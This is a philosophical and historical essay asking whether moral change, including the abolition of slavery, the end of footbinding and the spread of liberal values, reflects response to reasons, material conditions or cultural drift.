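Every belief has a cause, including the beliefs that debunkers rely on. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common objection to Street, which is that evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If this refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief, and whether fossils are evidence of dinosaurs would then depend on our attitudes. Street accepts the parallel and, according to *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), argued in 2009 that realism about reasons for belief is also false. Her position is consistent, but people who find that conclusion absurd will take it as evidence that her original argument is mistaken.

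Srinivasan raises a related problem for historical debunking. Many debunkers assume that people know something only if their way of forming beliefs couldn't easily have misled them. She remarks that philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If an accident of education discredits Clare's belief about slavery, a similar accident discredits the principle these debunkers rely on.

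Science is in a stronger position because scientists can test their beliefs. Leffler gives the example of someone who grew up believing that the wind howling at midnight is a ghost. They can go outside and look, or reproduce the sound in a laboratory. Mathematicians can't do this, but those from very different backgrounds can check the same proof and agree that it works. Philosophers seldom manage that, so general debunking arguments threaten philosophy far more than physics. They also threaten the claim that moral beliefs need a certain kind of cause, since that claim is itself philosophical.

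A narrower argument can avoid this problem by using only standards that the people it criticizes already accept. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. He was writing for slaveholders, and since he treated the wish to escape as a symptom, nothing a runaway said could have counted against the diagnosis. His readers would not have trusted a doctor who reasoned that way about their own complaints. We can see that his belief was unfounded without deciding what makes moral claims true, and we can examine the beliefs of abolitionists in the same way.

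## Wealth, technology and security as causes of value change

Many social scientists think liberal values have material causes. People in rich, safe, industrial countries tend to be more tolerant and egalitarian than people in poor and dangerous ones. Explanations differ on whether the main cause is energy, a secure childhood or the loss of fear.

### Energy, security and fear

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that each way of getting energy limits which societies can succeed and rewards people whose values suit it. Foragers can't store much wealth, so few of them can give orders to the rest. Farming societies need someone to organise labour and defend land, which favours people who accept hierarchy. Economies that run on coal and oil do better with educated workers who can change jobs and trade with strangers in peace. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling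 Value Change*, writes that on this theory tolerance of violence should fall at each stage, while acceptance of hierarchy should rise with farming and fall again with fossil fuels.

This pattern has exceptions. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had hereditary nobles and slaves. They lived on salmon, which they could catch in huge numbers and dry, so Morris could say that stored food matters more than whether people farm. Nazi Germany burned a lot of coal, but its values were violent and hierarchical. It lasted only twelve years, as one might expect of a society with unsuitable values, but Stalin's Soviet Union, which helped defeat it, was also violent and hierarchical. According to Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford objects that Morris simply assumes that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change.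 Morris needs evidence that societies with unsuitable values did lose out.

If Morris is right, today's values may stop being useful once people get their energy in another way. Sauer notes that no society in Morris's scheme has yet accepted both violence and hierarchy, and he thinks good institutions could prevent this from happening.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that security in childhood shapes people's values. People who grow up hungry or in a war tend to put order and income first, while those who grow up taking survival for granted care more about freedom and self-expression. Adults mostly keep the priorities they formed when young, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. An economic boom should therefore affect values decades later, and the gap between young and old should be widest in countries that grew rich quickly.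 The theory would be wrong if the young came to share their parents' priorities as they aged, and incomplete if people of all ages changed at once.

Robin Hanson thinks wealth is undoing the effects of farming. Farmers had to work long hours, stay in one place and obey, none of which came naturally to foragers. Fear of hunger, shame and the gods helped make farmers do these things. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson argues that people had time to adapt only partly to farming in ten thousand years. As they grow richer and less afraid, they return to forager ways. In a 2010 post quoted in Wei's *Liberals versus conservatives?*, Hanson makes an exception for schools and workplaces, which still rank people and order them around because industrial wealth depends on it.

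Hanson's theory predicts that wealth will make people more like foragers in many areas of life at once, from sex to politics, and that poverty will reverse this. The theory fits attitudes to violence poorly, because foragers, according to Morris, tolerated a good deal of violence, while rich societies tolerate very little. Forager equality also applied only within the band, so a return to it wouldn't explain concern for people on other continents.

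### What the surveys found

In 1970 Inglehart began asking people in six Western European countries which two of four national goals mattered most: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Among the oldest, people who chose order and prices outnumbered those who chose more say and free speech by more than ten to one. Among those born after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal. Surveys of the same generations up to 2006 found no tendency to care more about order and prices with age. This is good evidence that upbringing has a lasting effect on priorities, but not that secure people think differently about who deserves equal treatment, because the four goals didn't cover that topic.

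Generational replacement is also too slow to explain some changes. According to Gallup, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. If people spend about sixty years as adults, newcomers replace roughly 42 per cent of adults in 25 years. So even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every newcomer had supported it, support would have risen by 42 points, one less than the actual rise. Many people must have changed their minds as adults. Inglehart later accepted that such changes speed up once tolerance becomes the majority view, because people who want to conform then adopt it.

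Comparisons between countries support a link between wealth and values, but history matters too. In 2000 Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that richer ones were more tolerant and trusting, though a Protestant, Catholic, Confucian or communist past still made a difference. Democracy Digest reports Welzel's estimate that countries' broad cultural zones account for about 70 per cent of the variation in how democratic they are. In *Shared Cultural Ancestry Predicts the Global Diffusion of Democracy* (2022), Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues studied 221 modern and historical nations and found that those with related languages or religions tend to have similar political histories, so Norway and Sweden, which are both rich and liberal, hardly count as two separate tests of whether wealth makes people liberal.

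Some researchers have found that values changed before income or democracy did. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, found that secular and cosmopolitan values predicted later growth in income, while growth didn't predict later changes in those values. Ruck, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *The cultural foundations of modern democracies*, used answers from nearly 500,000 people in 109 countries and found that openness to diversity came before democracy, even when they allowed for income and shared ancestry.

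Nobody surveyed the world's values in 1920, so these researchers had to infer them. In *Cultural Foundations of Modern Democracies*, his account of the second study, Ruck explains that he assumed people acquire their values when young. The answers of an Italian woman born in 1920 and interviewed in 1990 therefore count as evidence about values in her youth. But if Italy's growth after 1950 made Italians of all ages more tolerant, her answers would partly reflect that growth, while the method would date them to before it. Tolerance would then wrongly seem to have come first. The American figures show that older people can change a great deal, so these studies weaken the case that wealth came first but do not refute it.

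### Hanson's objection to Huemer

Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress*, his 2015 reply to Huemer, that wealth explains liberal values better than the discovery of moral truth does. Surveys show that national values vary mainly along two dimensions, one of which closely follows average wealth. Richer nations score higher on it, nations' scores rise as they grow richer, and unusual jumps in wealth go with unusual jumps in score. Hanson thinks wealth leads to these values, as it leads to more roads and televisions. That comparison is weak, since tolerance of newcomers or an interest in education could make a country richer in a way that owning televisions couldn't.

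Huemer objects to explaining liberal values by wealth because past aristocrats were rich but not at all liberal. Hanson replies that richer people within a country are no more liberal than their neighbours. If the wealth of the whole society is what matters, a duke in a poor country should be as illiberal as everyone else. Hanson notes a similar pattern in medical spending. Rich societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine than poor ones do, but rich people spend a smaller share than their poorer neighbours.

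Huemer also asks why people would have evolved to become liberal when their society gets rich, since almost all societies were poor until recently. Hanson replies that the change needn't be useful in today's conditions, and that nobody can yet fully explain how genes lead values to vary with circumstances. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character mocks the demand for a gene by asking which gene makes people fly when they are in a hurry and take the bus when they want to save money.

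Hanson's claim about individuals may be too strong. Schmitz (2022) finds that in rich democracies it is mainly the lower classes who have been slower to take up liberal values. But class isn't the same as income, and the difference may come from education. If so, the reason could be that educated people have heard more arguments, or just that they have picked up one another's opinions.

Hanson adds that rational learning shouldn't produce a steady trend. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will make you more confident of something, you should be more confident already. But the trend is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't yet know the answer. Suppose you are 50 per cent sure that slavery is wrong and hear from a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time. You will end up at 80 or 20 per cent, and as far as you know, each is equally likely. If slavery is in fact wrong, though, your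 average confidence afterwards will be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68 per cent. So people who are learning a truth will tend to move towards it, and a historian looking back could see a trend.

A better objection is that people who learn from one another should end up with similar views, so moral learning doesn't easily explain why rich and poor countries still differ. Huemer could reply that wealth affects how well people learn, for instance by paying for schools, but that would make wealth part of his explanation too.

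### Why footbinding ended

Families in much of China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, usually from about age five, breaking or bending the bones to keep the feet small. Foreign missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, Chinese reformers followed, and the government banned it in the early twentieth century. By 1950 it had almost disappeared. Appiah attributes the decline to shame and concern for national honour, but some anthropologists think factories contributed more.

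In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates argue that bound feet kept young girls at home, where they could spin and weave. An eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi remembered her mother saying that nobody would want her with such big feet. After binding them, her mother made her sit down and spin thread. The practice survived rebellions, famines and the fall of the empire. Bossen told CNN (2017) that it died out only when factory-made and imported cloth made the girls' work worthless.

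Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, tested this idea with interviews with 7,683 elderly women from inland, mostly rural areas. Girls who did handwork for sale or wages had about 1.6 times the odds of having bound feet, after adjusting for birth year, county, family wealth and other factors. Two-thirds of those asked had heard of a ban when they were girls, but knowing about it made no difference to whether their feet were bound.

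This evidence is weaker than it looks. The link between footbinding and paid handwork was solid in Sichuan, but in the 11 other provinces it was not clearly different from zero once the researchers resampled their data. The link was also small, about equal to being born two or three years earlier. A girl's odds of having bound feet were about six times higher if her mother had them, which suggests that custom mattered, though a mother also had to know how to bind feet. Girls with bound feet did not spin more each day than other girls. What a girl knew of a ban is also a poor guide to what her parents knew.

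The economic explanation doesn't depend only on differences between girls, because cheap factory thread lowered the value of everyone's handwork. Some women remembered raw cotton selling for more than the thread they could spin from it. Factory thread reached villages far from railways later, which would help explain why binding lasted longer there. But pamphlets and city fashions also reached these villages late, and in coastal cities the campaigns against binding arrived at about the same time as the factories.

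Taiwan's Japanese rulers campaigned against footbinding from 1895 but didn't outlaw binding young girls' feet until 1915. Cheng, Fan and Wu report in *Sweet Unbinding* (2021) that in 1905, 75 to 80 per cent of women over about 26 in the island's largest ethnic group had bound feet, compared with 55 per cent of girls aged 11 to 15. The campaigns had apparently persuaded many parents not to bind their daughters' feet. Unbinding was painful, and fewer than 1 per cent of women whose feet had been bound had unbound them by then, but 63 per cent had by 1915.

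In between, farmers had planted far more sugar cane, which needed about five times as much women's labour as rice on the same area of land. Unbinding was more common in the townships that planted more cane. Since these townships might have differed in other ways, Cheng and colleagues used the railways that sugar companies had built only to carry cane, which should have affected women's feet only through farming. They estimate that one standard deviation more land planted with cane raised the share of women who unbound their feet by about 19 percentage points. Official pressure around the 1915 ban may explain some of the rise across the island, but it doesn't obviously explain the differences between townships.

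So the campaigns probably did a lot to stop new bindings in Taiwan, while work did more to make women undo old ones. Neither result shows how far anyone's values changed, because a mother who stops binding when thread no longer sells may still admire small feet. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips note that footbinding ended in rural China even though women still believed, wrongly, that it led to a better marriage.

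### Freeing people to think, or changing what pays

Even when wealth does change people's values, they may still be responding to reasons. The enabling reading of a material cause is that security frees people to notice or act on reasons that already applied. For example, a villager who no longer fears famine can consider whether outsiders deserve better treatment. The replacing reading is that new conditions only change what benefits people, who then adopt whatever values suit them. A character in Alexander's dialogue points out that rich people seldom shoplift, because they have little to gain, and suggests that the American North condemned slavery so easily because cotton didn't grow there. Many economic explanations of abolition rest on a similar idea.

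Material change can also alter the reasons for holding a value. Before penicillin, a society had some reason to discourage casual sex, because syphilis could kill people who had done nothing risky themselves. Once doctors could cure it, that reason became much weaker. People who then relaxed their views were responding to reasons, even though a drug caused their views to change.

In *Does Prosperity Make Us Utilitarian?*, Bryan Caplan raises a difficulty for the replacing reading by asking how being rich could make caring about outsiders serve one's own interests. A rich country gains little by helping a distant one. A defender of the reading could answer that people don't have to benefit from such concern as long as it requires little sacrifice, but then it should disappear when it requires a large one.

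Security might change values by enabling people to respond to reasons, or only by changing which values serve their interests. To test these explanations, we can compare societies that are equally rich and safe but differ in how much people would lose from a reform and in whether they have heard the case for it. If the first explanation is right, values should change mainly where people have heard good arguments, even if they would lose a lot from the reform. If the second is right, values should change mainly where people would lose little, whether or not they have heard the arguments. When a cruel practice becomes profitable in a society that stays safe, the first explanation predicts that people will keep condemning it, while the second predicts that they will find excuses for it.

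A return to older values after a disaster wouldn't settle the question. Alexander's character expects illiberal morality to come back at once if civilisation collapsed, but this is consistent with both readings, since hunger changes which behaviour is advantageous and also makes it harder to think about anyone else. The rich Gulf monarchies aren't a good test either. Their values have changed less than their wealth would suggest, but they restrict public argument, and oil revenue makes women's paid work less necessary.

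Taiwan offers a closer test. Parents there who stopped binding their daughters' feet before 1905 did so before the sugar boom, when the main change was that they had heard the campaign against footbinding. That favours the enabling reading, unless they were only trying to please the government. The women who kept their feet bound until cane brought them work had heard the same campaign, but unbinding their feet was painful.

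Meat may provide another test. Alexander's character predicts that people will suddenly respect animals once someone invents a cheap substitute. For now, giving up meat is a sacrifice, and security and argument together haven't stopped most people in rich countries from eating it. Suppose a substitute became cheap. If attitudes to animals improved just as much where nobody had heard the arguments against eating meat, the replacing reading would be right about meat. If attitudes improved mainly where people had heard the arguments, and the improvement lasted after the substitute became expensive again, the lower price would have helped people act on reasons they already had.

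## The abolition of slavery as a test case

Every country has outlawed slavery, and historians know a good deal about who campaigned against it, what they argued and how much they stood to lose. Abolition is therefore a better case than meat-eating for testing whether people change their values in response to reasons or because the change suits them.

### Two centuries of abolition

Enslaved people have always rebelled and run away, but before the eighteenth century nobody organised a movement to end slavery everywhere. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes earlier objections to slavery as narrower. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans, and Muslim reformers in West Africa later tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians.

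The first lasting opposition came from the Quakers, a Protestant group that rejected war and let any member speak at worship. After the Germantown protest against slavery in 1688, Quakers who opposed slavery took most of a century to win over the other members, many of whom owned slaves. By the late 1770s American Quakers were expelling members who refused to free their slaves. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher in Philadelphia, sent pamphlets against slavery all over the colonies and to England.

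In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to abolish the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican member, toured the ports collecting evidence, and William Wilberforce took the cause to Parliament. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions, and many gave up slave-grown sugar. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery itself in most of the empire. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, and made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners until 1838.

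Slaves in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, freed themselves. They rebelled in 1791, forced France to accept abolition, defeated the army Napoleon sent to regain control, and founded Haiti in 1804.

The northern American states began to end slavery in the 1770s, mostly in stages. It took the Civil War of 1861–65 to end slavery in the South, where about four million people were still enslaved in 1860. In 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. Ethiopia followed in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in the early 1980s, though Mauritania didn't make owning a slave a crime until 2007.

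### Did slavery stop paying?

British historians long treated abolition as proof of their country's virtue. Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, rejected this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, and that industrialists then turned against the West Indian planters, whose colonies were losing value and whose protected market kept sugar expensive. He pointed out that owners in Jamaica abandoned 65 plantations between 1799 and 1807, and that creditors had lawsuits pending against 115 more.

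Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain gave up the slave trade while it was flourishing. In the years before 1807, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Emancipation raised the price of sugar in British shops by about half, which cost the public some £21 million over seven years. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it almost 2 per cent of national income a year from 1807 to 1867.

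The price of slaves also suggests that slavery was still profitable for planters in the 1830s. Based on recent sales, officials valued the roughly 800,000 people Parliament freed at about £45 million, or £56 each. Nobody would have paid that much without expecting a slave's work to be worth more than food and lodging. However, slavery could enrich planters without benefiting Britain as a whole. High duties on foreign sugar raised West Indian planters' profits at the expense of British shoppers, so supporters of free trade had a reason to dislike the planters however rich they were. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that this part of Williams's argument lasted longer than his claim about decline.

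Recent work supports Williams's claim that slavery helped finance British industry. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023) compared places using the effects of bad weather, which made some slave voyages deadlier and so changed investors' wealth for reasons unrelated to their home towns' economies. They found that wealth from slavery led to more cotton mills and fewer farm jobs. They estimate that it raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of growth, and local income by more than 40 per cent in the places most involved. But if slavery made Britain that much richer, it is harder to believe that Britain abolished it for economic gain.

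A similar argument about the United States is weaker. The online essay *Value evolution* proposes that mechanical reapers were making slavery uneconomical by the time of the Civil War, and that the South would soon have renounced it anyway. But reapers cut grain, and Southern planters mainly grew cotton, which machines didn't pick on a large scale until after the Second World War. In 1860 the South's slaves had a market value of at least $3 billion, more than all the country's railways and factories combined.

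### Why manufacturers opposed slavery

British manufacturers opposed slavery more than other wealthy groups did. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery or the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. Industrialising places sent more. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories on a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, and they tended to sign before merchants and lawyers. In 1833, members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely to vote for lower payments to slave owners and better terms for enslaved people.

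Figueroa and Fouka found little sign that these politicians expected to profit from abolition. Those who favoured free trade were not noticeably keener on it, and textile manufacturers voted much like other industrialists. But they had little to lose by it. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to a plantation, compared with 30 per cent of the merchants, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of the nobility. If only money mattered, the nobles should have been almost as willing to abolish slavery as the manufacturers, but they seem to have been less willing than the merchants. The manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness, even in debates unrelated to slavery.

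Historians disagree about why industrial capitalism should have encouraged such values. In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), David Brion Davis argued that antislavery suited employers because it identified oppression with the whip and the auction, so a mill worker on fourteen-hour shifts could seem free by comparison. He thought abolitionists' class position made some kinds of suffering easier for them to notice than others, but he didn't accuse them of lying.

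Thomas Haskell objected in 1985 that this doesn't explain why anyone began to feel responsible for strangers at all. He pointed out that most of us know people are starving far away, and could sell our belongings and go to help, yet we don't feel like murderers for staying at home. If we could save a starving person by some easy and familiar method, we would feel guilty for not using it. According to Haskell, we feel responsible for a distant evil when four conditions hold:

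1. We think it is right to help strangers.
2. We see that our own actions or omissions help the evil continue.
3. We know a way to stop it.
4. That way is so ordinary that failing to use it would seem strange.

Haskell thought markets helped create the last three. Merchants and manufacturers had to keep promises over long periods and foresee how their decisions would affect people they never met. People who were used to acting at a distance could more easily see a link between the sugar in their tea and a whipping in Jamaica, and imagine doing something about it.

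Davis answered in 1987 that he had mainly been explaining why powerful people came to accept antislavery ideas, rather than where the ideas came from. That makes the two theories partly compatible. Neither fully fits the evidence. The Dutch were pioneers of long-distance trade, but they had only a small antislavery movement and kept slavery in their colonies until 1863. Overseas merchants had more practice than manufacturers in acting at a distance, yet they were slower to turn against slavery, probably because more of them made their living from it.

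As for Davis's argument, the industrial towns also petitioned for wider political rights and on behalf of religious minorities, so their concern went beyond slaves. But neither cause threatened an employer's control of his workers. Factory reform did, and many mill owners resisted it. Still, talk of slavery didn't always protect the owners. In 1830 the campaigner Richard Oastler published "Yorkshire Slavery", a letter comparing children in the woollen mills to slaves. In 1833 Parliament limited children's working hours as well as ending colonial slavery.

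### Why the movement began in the 1780s

Markets and factories developed too gradually to explain why a national campaign appeared in 1787. The idea that slavery is wrong was not new either. Roman and medieval lawyers had described slavery as contrary to nature, though they thought human law could allow it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown stresses that people seldom act on such beliefs. He compares slavery to eating meat, which people do even though they know it involves needless cruelty.

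John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s, so he knew exactly what happened on board, and he was deeply religious. Yet, as the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts, he had no moral scruples about the trade until later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argues that the American Revolution turned vague unease about slavery into a political issue. Colonists who objected to Parliament's taxes appealed to their natural rights. British writers answered that slaveholders had no right to talk about liberty, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Few people on either side intended to free any slaves. But they were now treating slavery as something people were to blame for, rather than as part of how the world worked, and opposing it had become a way to show one's virtue.

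After Britain lost the American war in 1783, some of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and various groups found antislavery useful. Evangelicals hoped it would make piety fashionable, and Quakers saw it as part of what set them apart. Clarkson, who was in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think such motives made them insincere. Calling the Americans slaveholders could embarrass them only because people on both sides already suspected that slavery was wrong.

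Most British people also had little to lose by opposing slavery, since they owned no slaves and had never seen a plantation. The Quakers show how much this mattered. Quakers in Pennsylvania, where slaves made up a small part of the workforce, turned against slavery, while those in Barbados, where the whole economy depended on it, silenced the few who objected. The two communities shared a religion, so the difference favours the replacing reading, on which people adopt the values that suit their circumstances. But most of the Pennsylvania Quakers who owned slaves eventually gave them up, even though they lost by it. Having little at stake seems to have made people willing to listen to the case against slavery, and some of them then accepted a real loss.

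### Resistance by enslaved people

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses abolition at length in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) but says little about resistance by slaves. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says he is interested in what is hard to explain, and quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious".

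Slaves' resistance is easy to explain, but it was still an important cause of abolition. Slaves had always resisted, so resistance alone can't explain why slavery ended when it did. It had more effect once free people were divided over slavery. Tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, just as reformers were about to gain control of Parliament. The rebellion helped convince members that slavery put the colonies at risk. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Northern armies, and about 180,000 black men fought for the North. In Brazil, so many slaves walked off the coffee plantations in 1887 and 1888 that owners had little left to defend. Rebellion could also backfire, and Brown thinks the violence in Haiti damaged the abolitionist cause in France.

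A government that frees slaves out of fear may not have learned anything about slavery, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that resistance can also teach people something. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she describes morality as a set of rules that everyone living under them could accept. Powerful people are badly placed to judge whether everyone could accept the existing rules, because they benefit from them and can ignore complaints. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than Northern workers. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers didn't go south asking to be enslaved.

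Anderson (2015) thinks that argument alone does little to correct this bias. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, she finds that appeals to the Golden Rule largely failed in the American debate. A slaveholder could accept the rule and say that, if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. Even opponents of slavery had biases. In 1781 the French philosopher Condorcet agreed that slavery violated people's rights, but proposed to free many slaves only after decades, though he wanted women to have equal rights at once. In 1807 Wilberforce wrote that slaves weren't yet fit for freedom, as the Acton Institute notes.

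Anderson therefore thinks the powerful need to meet people who refuse to cooperate. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) compares what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each country, freed people fought over the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them.

Mass refusal isn't always evidence of injustice, though. White Southerners fought a war to keep slavery, and a century later many resisted desegregation just as stubbornly. Anderson can reply that they were defending their power over other people, while the slaves were objecting to what others did to them. That is a good reply, but it relies on a moral distinction that protest alone can't establish.

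### MacAskill's case that abolition was contingent

MacAskill thinks slavery could easily have survived to the present. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Slavery existed in most large societies for thousands of years without any movement to abolish it everywhere.
2. Economic change didn't make abolition inevitable, because slavery was still profitable and slaves could do many jobs that machines couldn't.
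3. Liberal ideas didn't make it inevitable either, because societies can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time.
4. The British campaign succeeded because of unusual circumstances and the efforts of a small number of people.
5. Abolition elsewhere owed so much to British example and pressure that it was effectively one event.
6. So if the British campaign had failed, slavery might well be legal and widespread today.

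The second premise is well supported. Slaves in ancient Greece and Rome worked as craftsmen, bankers and officials, and owners have always used slaves for sex and domestic service. The historian David Eltis doubts the third. He thinks once north-western Europeans believed everyone had a right not to be coerced, they became very likely to turn against slavery. MacAskill replies that the United States conscripted men to fight in Vietnam, and that its constitution still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. These examples show that inconsistency can last, though in both cases people can point to a difference from slavery, such as a war or a conviction.

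The fourth premise combines two claims that Wyman-McCarthy separates. Brown emphasises how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists. Brown calls Clarkson the most important person in the British movement, but thinks a movement might still have formed if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child. Brown believes that once the movement existed, some legal attack on slavery became much more likely. Activists could then lose for years and wait for a friendlier Parliament, as they did before 1807 and again before 1833. Still, the wait could have been long. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, reportedly said he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

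The obvious objection to the fifth premise is that so many countries abolished slavery. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* counts this as part of a worldwide liberal trend. Brown's claim that no country acted independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, before the London committee existed. Haiti's slaves didn't need a British example. In 1801 Korea freed about 66,000 government-owned slaves, which gained it taxpayers, though private slavery remained legal until 1894. But the Pennsylvanians read the same Quaker pamphlets as the British, and Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the main French abolitionist society after meeting Clarkson in London. So abolition had several beginnings that were only partly separate.

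Even if the British campaign was a lucky accident, another might have come along later. Suppose each 25-year generation had a 5 per cent chance of producing a successful abolition movement. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, over 250 years, and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, over a thousand years. On these assumptions, if the British movement had failed, slavery would probably still be legal today but would likely be abolished eventually. MacAskill accepts that abolition might have been contingent only on a scale of centuries or millennia. The long history of slavery suggests that the chance was once much lower than 5 per cent, but printing and mass politics may have raised it.

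Few countries have restored slavery after abolishing it, which counts against random drift. The clearest exception is France, which restored slavery in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. But that abolition has lasted doesn't show it was inevitable, since slavery itself had lasted for millennia. British warships and, later, international treaties also made slavery harder to restore.

Forced labour returned on a huge scale in two industrial states, so industry doesn't make it obsolete. By MacAskill's figures, Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at the peak they made up a quarter of its workforce. In the Soviet Union, forced labour peaked in 1946 at about six million people, or 8 per cent of the working population.

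However, neither state brought back a legal market in which private citizens could own and inherit people. The change in values that abolitionists achieved was partly a rejection of owning people, and that rejection survived better than the wider idea that nobody should have to work under threat of violence. The wider idea had been weak elsewhere too. From 1901 Mississippi ran a prison farm called Parchman, where prisoners, most of them black, picked cotton under threat of whipping and made the state a large profit. But the Nazis' enemies at least treated mass forced labour as a serious crime. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Fritz Sauckel, who had run the Nazi labour programme, and he was hanged.

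### Good reasons and lucky timing

If Williams was right that Parliament acted because the sugar colonies were in decline, abolition didn't track reasons. Parliament would have kept slavery had the colonies prospered, however much the slaves suffered. Haskell's theory is more encouraging, because if markets taught people to notice distant harm, they helped people respond to a reason that had existed all along. On Davis's theory, the reasons against slavery were real, but powerful people accepted them partly because they could do so without questioning how they treated their own workers. Such a process tracks reasons only when they are convenient to accept.

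Brown's and MacAskill's accounts address why abolition happened when it did, but a change can depend on lucky timing and still be justified by reasons. One test of whether people were responding to those reasons is whether a campaign for slavery could have done as well with the same luck. From the 1830s American slaveholders had plenty of money, newspapers and preachers, and they argued that slavery was good for everyone. They persuaded many white Southerners, but made few converts in places where people had nothing to gain from slavery. Abolitionists did much better with such people, and even persuaded some slaveholders. This is fairly good evidence that the strength of the arguments mattered once people were paying attention, although most people with no stake in slavery had ignored it for centuries.

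## Moral fashion and cultural drift

If people pick up moral views the way they pick up hairstyles, it is hard to explain why American slaveholders failed to win over people with no stake in slavery. Robin Hanson, however, thinks most recent value change happened roughly that way. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he says that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". He calls this process cultural drift and expects it to bring modern civilisation into decline.

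Writers use "drift" for at least three processes. People may copy one another at random, so a view's popularity changes by chance. They may adopt new views early because doing so earns them status, which is moral fashion. Or societies may no longer die out when their values harm them, so harmful values last longer than they used to. All three can happen at once, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

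### Copying at random

Gabora (2011) gives the biologists' definition, on which drift is a change in how common different variants are that comes from random sampling in a finite population. The simplest version is the neutral model, in which no variant is more attractive than any other. Suppose N people each hold one of two views, and a share p of them holds the first. At each step, everyone picks a person at random and adopts that person's view. On average p stays the same, but by luck a few more or a few less than expected will pick someone who holds the first view. The variance of the change in p is:

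p(1 − p)/N

If 100 people start out evenly divided, the share holding each view changes with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points per step, so opinion can swing a long way in a few years. With a million people, the standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, and everyone would take about 1.4 million steps on average to agree.

Gabora mentions that researchers have found this kind of drift in baby names and dog breeds. Chance can noticeably change a name's popularity because most names are rare. If ten babies in a million get a name, chance will typically move next year's number by about three, or nearly a third. If half a million people in a million hold a moral view, chance will typically move that number by about 500, or 0.1 per cent.

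American support for same-sex marriage rose by 43 percentage points between 1996 and 2021, a change too large for neutral copying to explain. If 200 million adults had each copied somebody at random once a year, support would typically have changed by about 0.016 points over those 25 years. Even if they had done so every day, it would typically have changed by about 0.3 points.

Chance could matter more if a few people had most of the influence. If everyone copied the same hundred prominent people, who copied one another once a year, support would typically move by about 21 points in 25 years, so a rise of 43 points would be unusual but not astonishing. A small, steady pressure towards the view could also produce that rise. Support would have gone from 27 to 70 per cent in 25 years if the ratio of supporters to everyone else had grown by 7.6 per cent a year. The calculation doesn't show whether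 that pressure came from status, from conformity once the view was popular, or from better arguments.

### Why morals might have fashions

In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson notes that people admire those who spot a good new thing early. Early adopters look clever and well informed whether they have joined a lasting improvement or a change that won't last. People therefore have a reason to keep starting fashions, and to drop them once low-status people join in. A new fashion needn't be better than the old one, as long as it isn't clearly worse.

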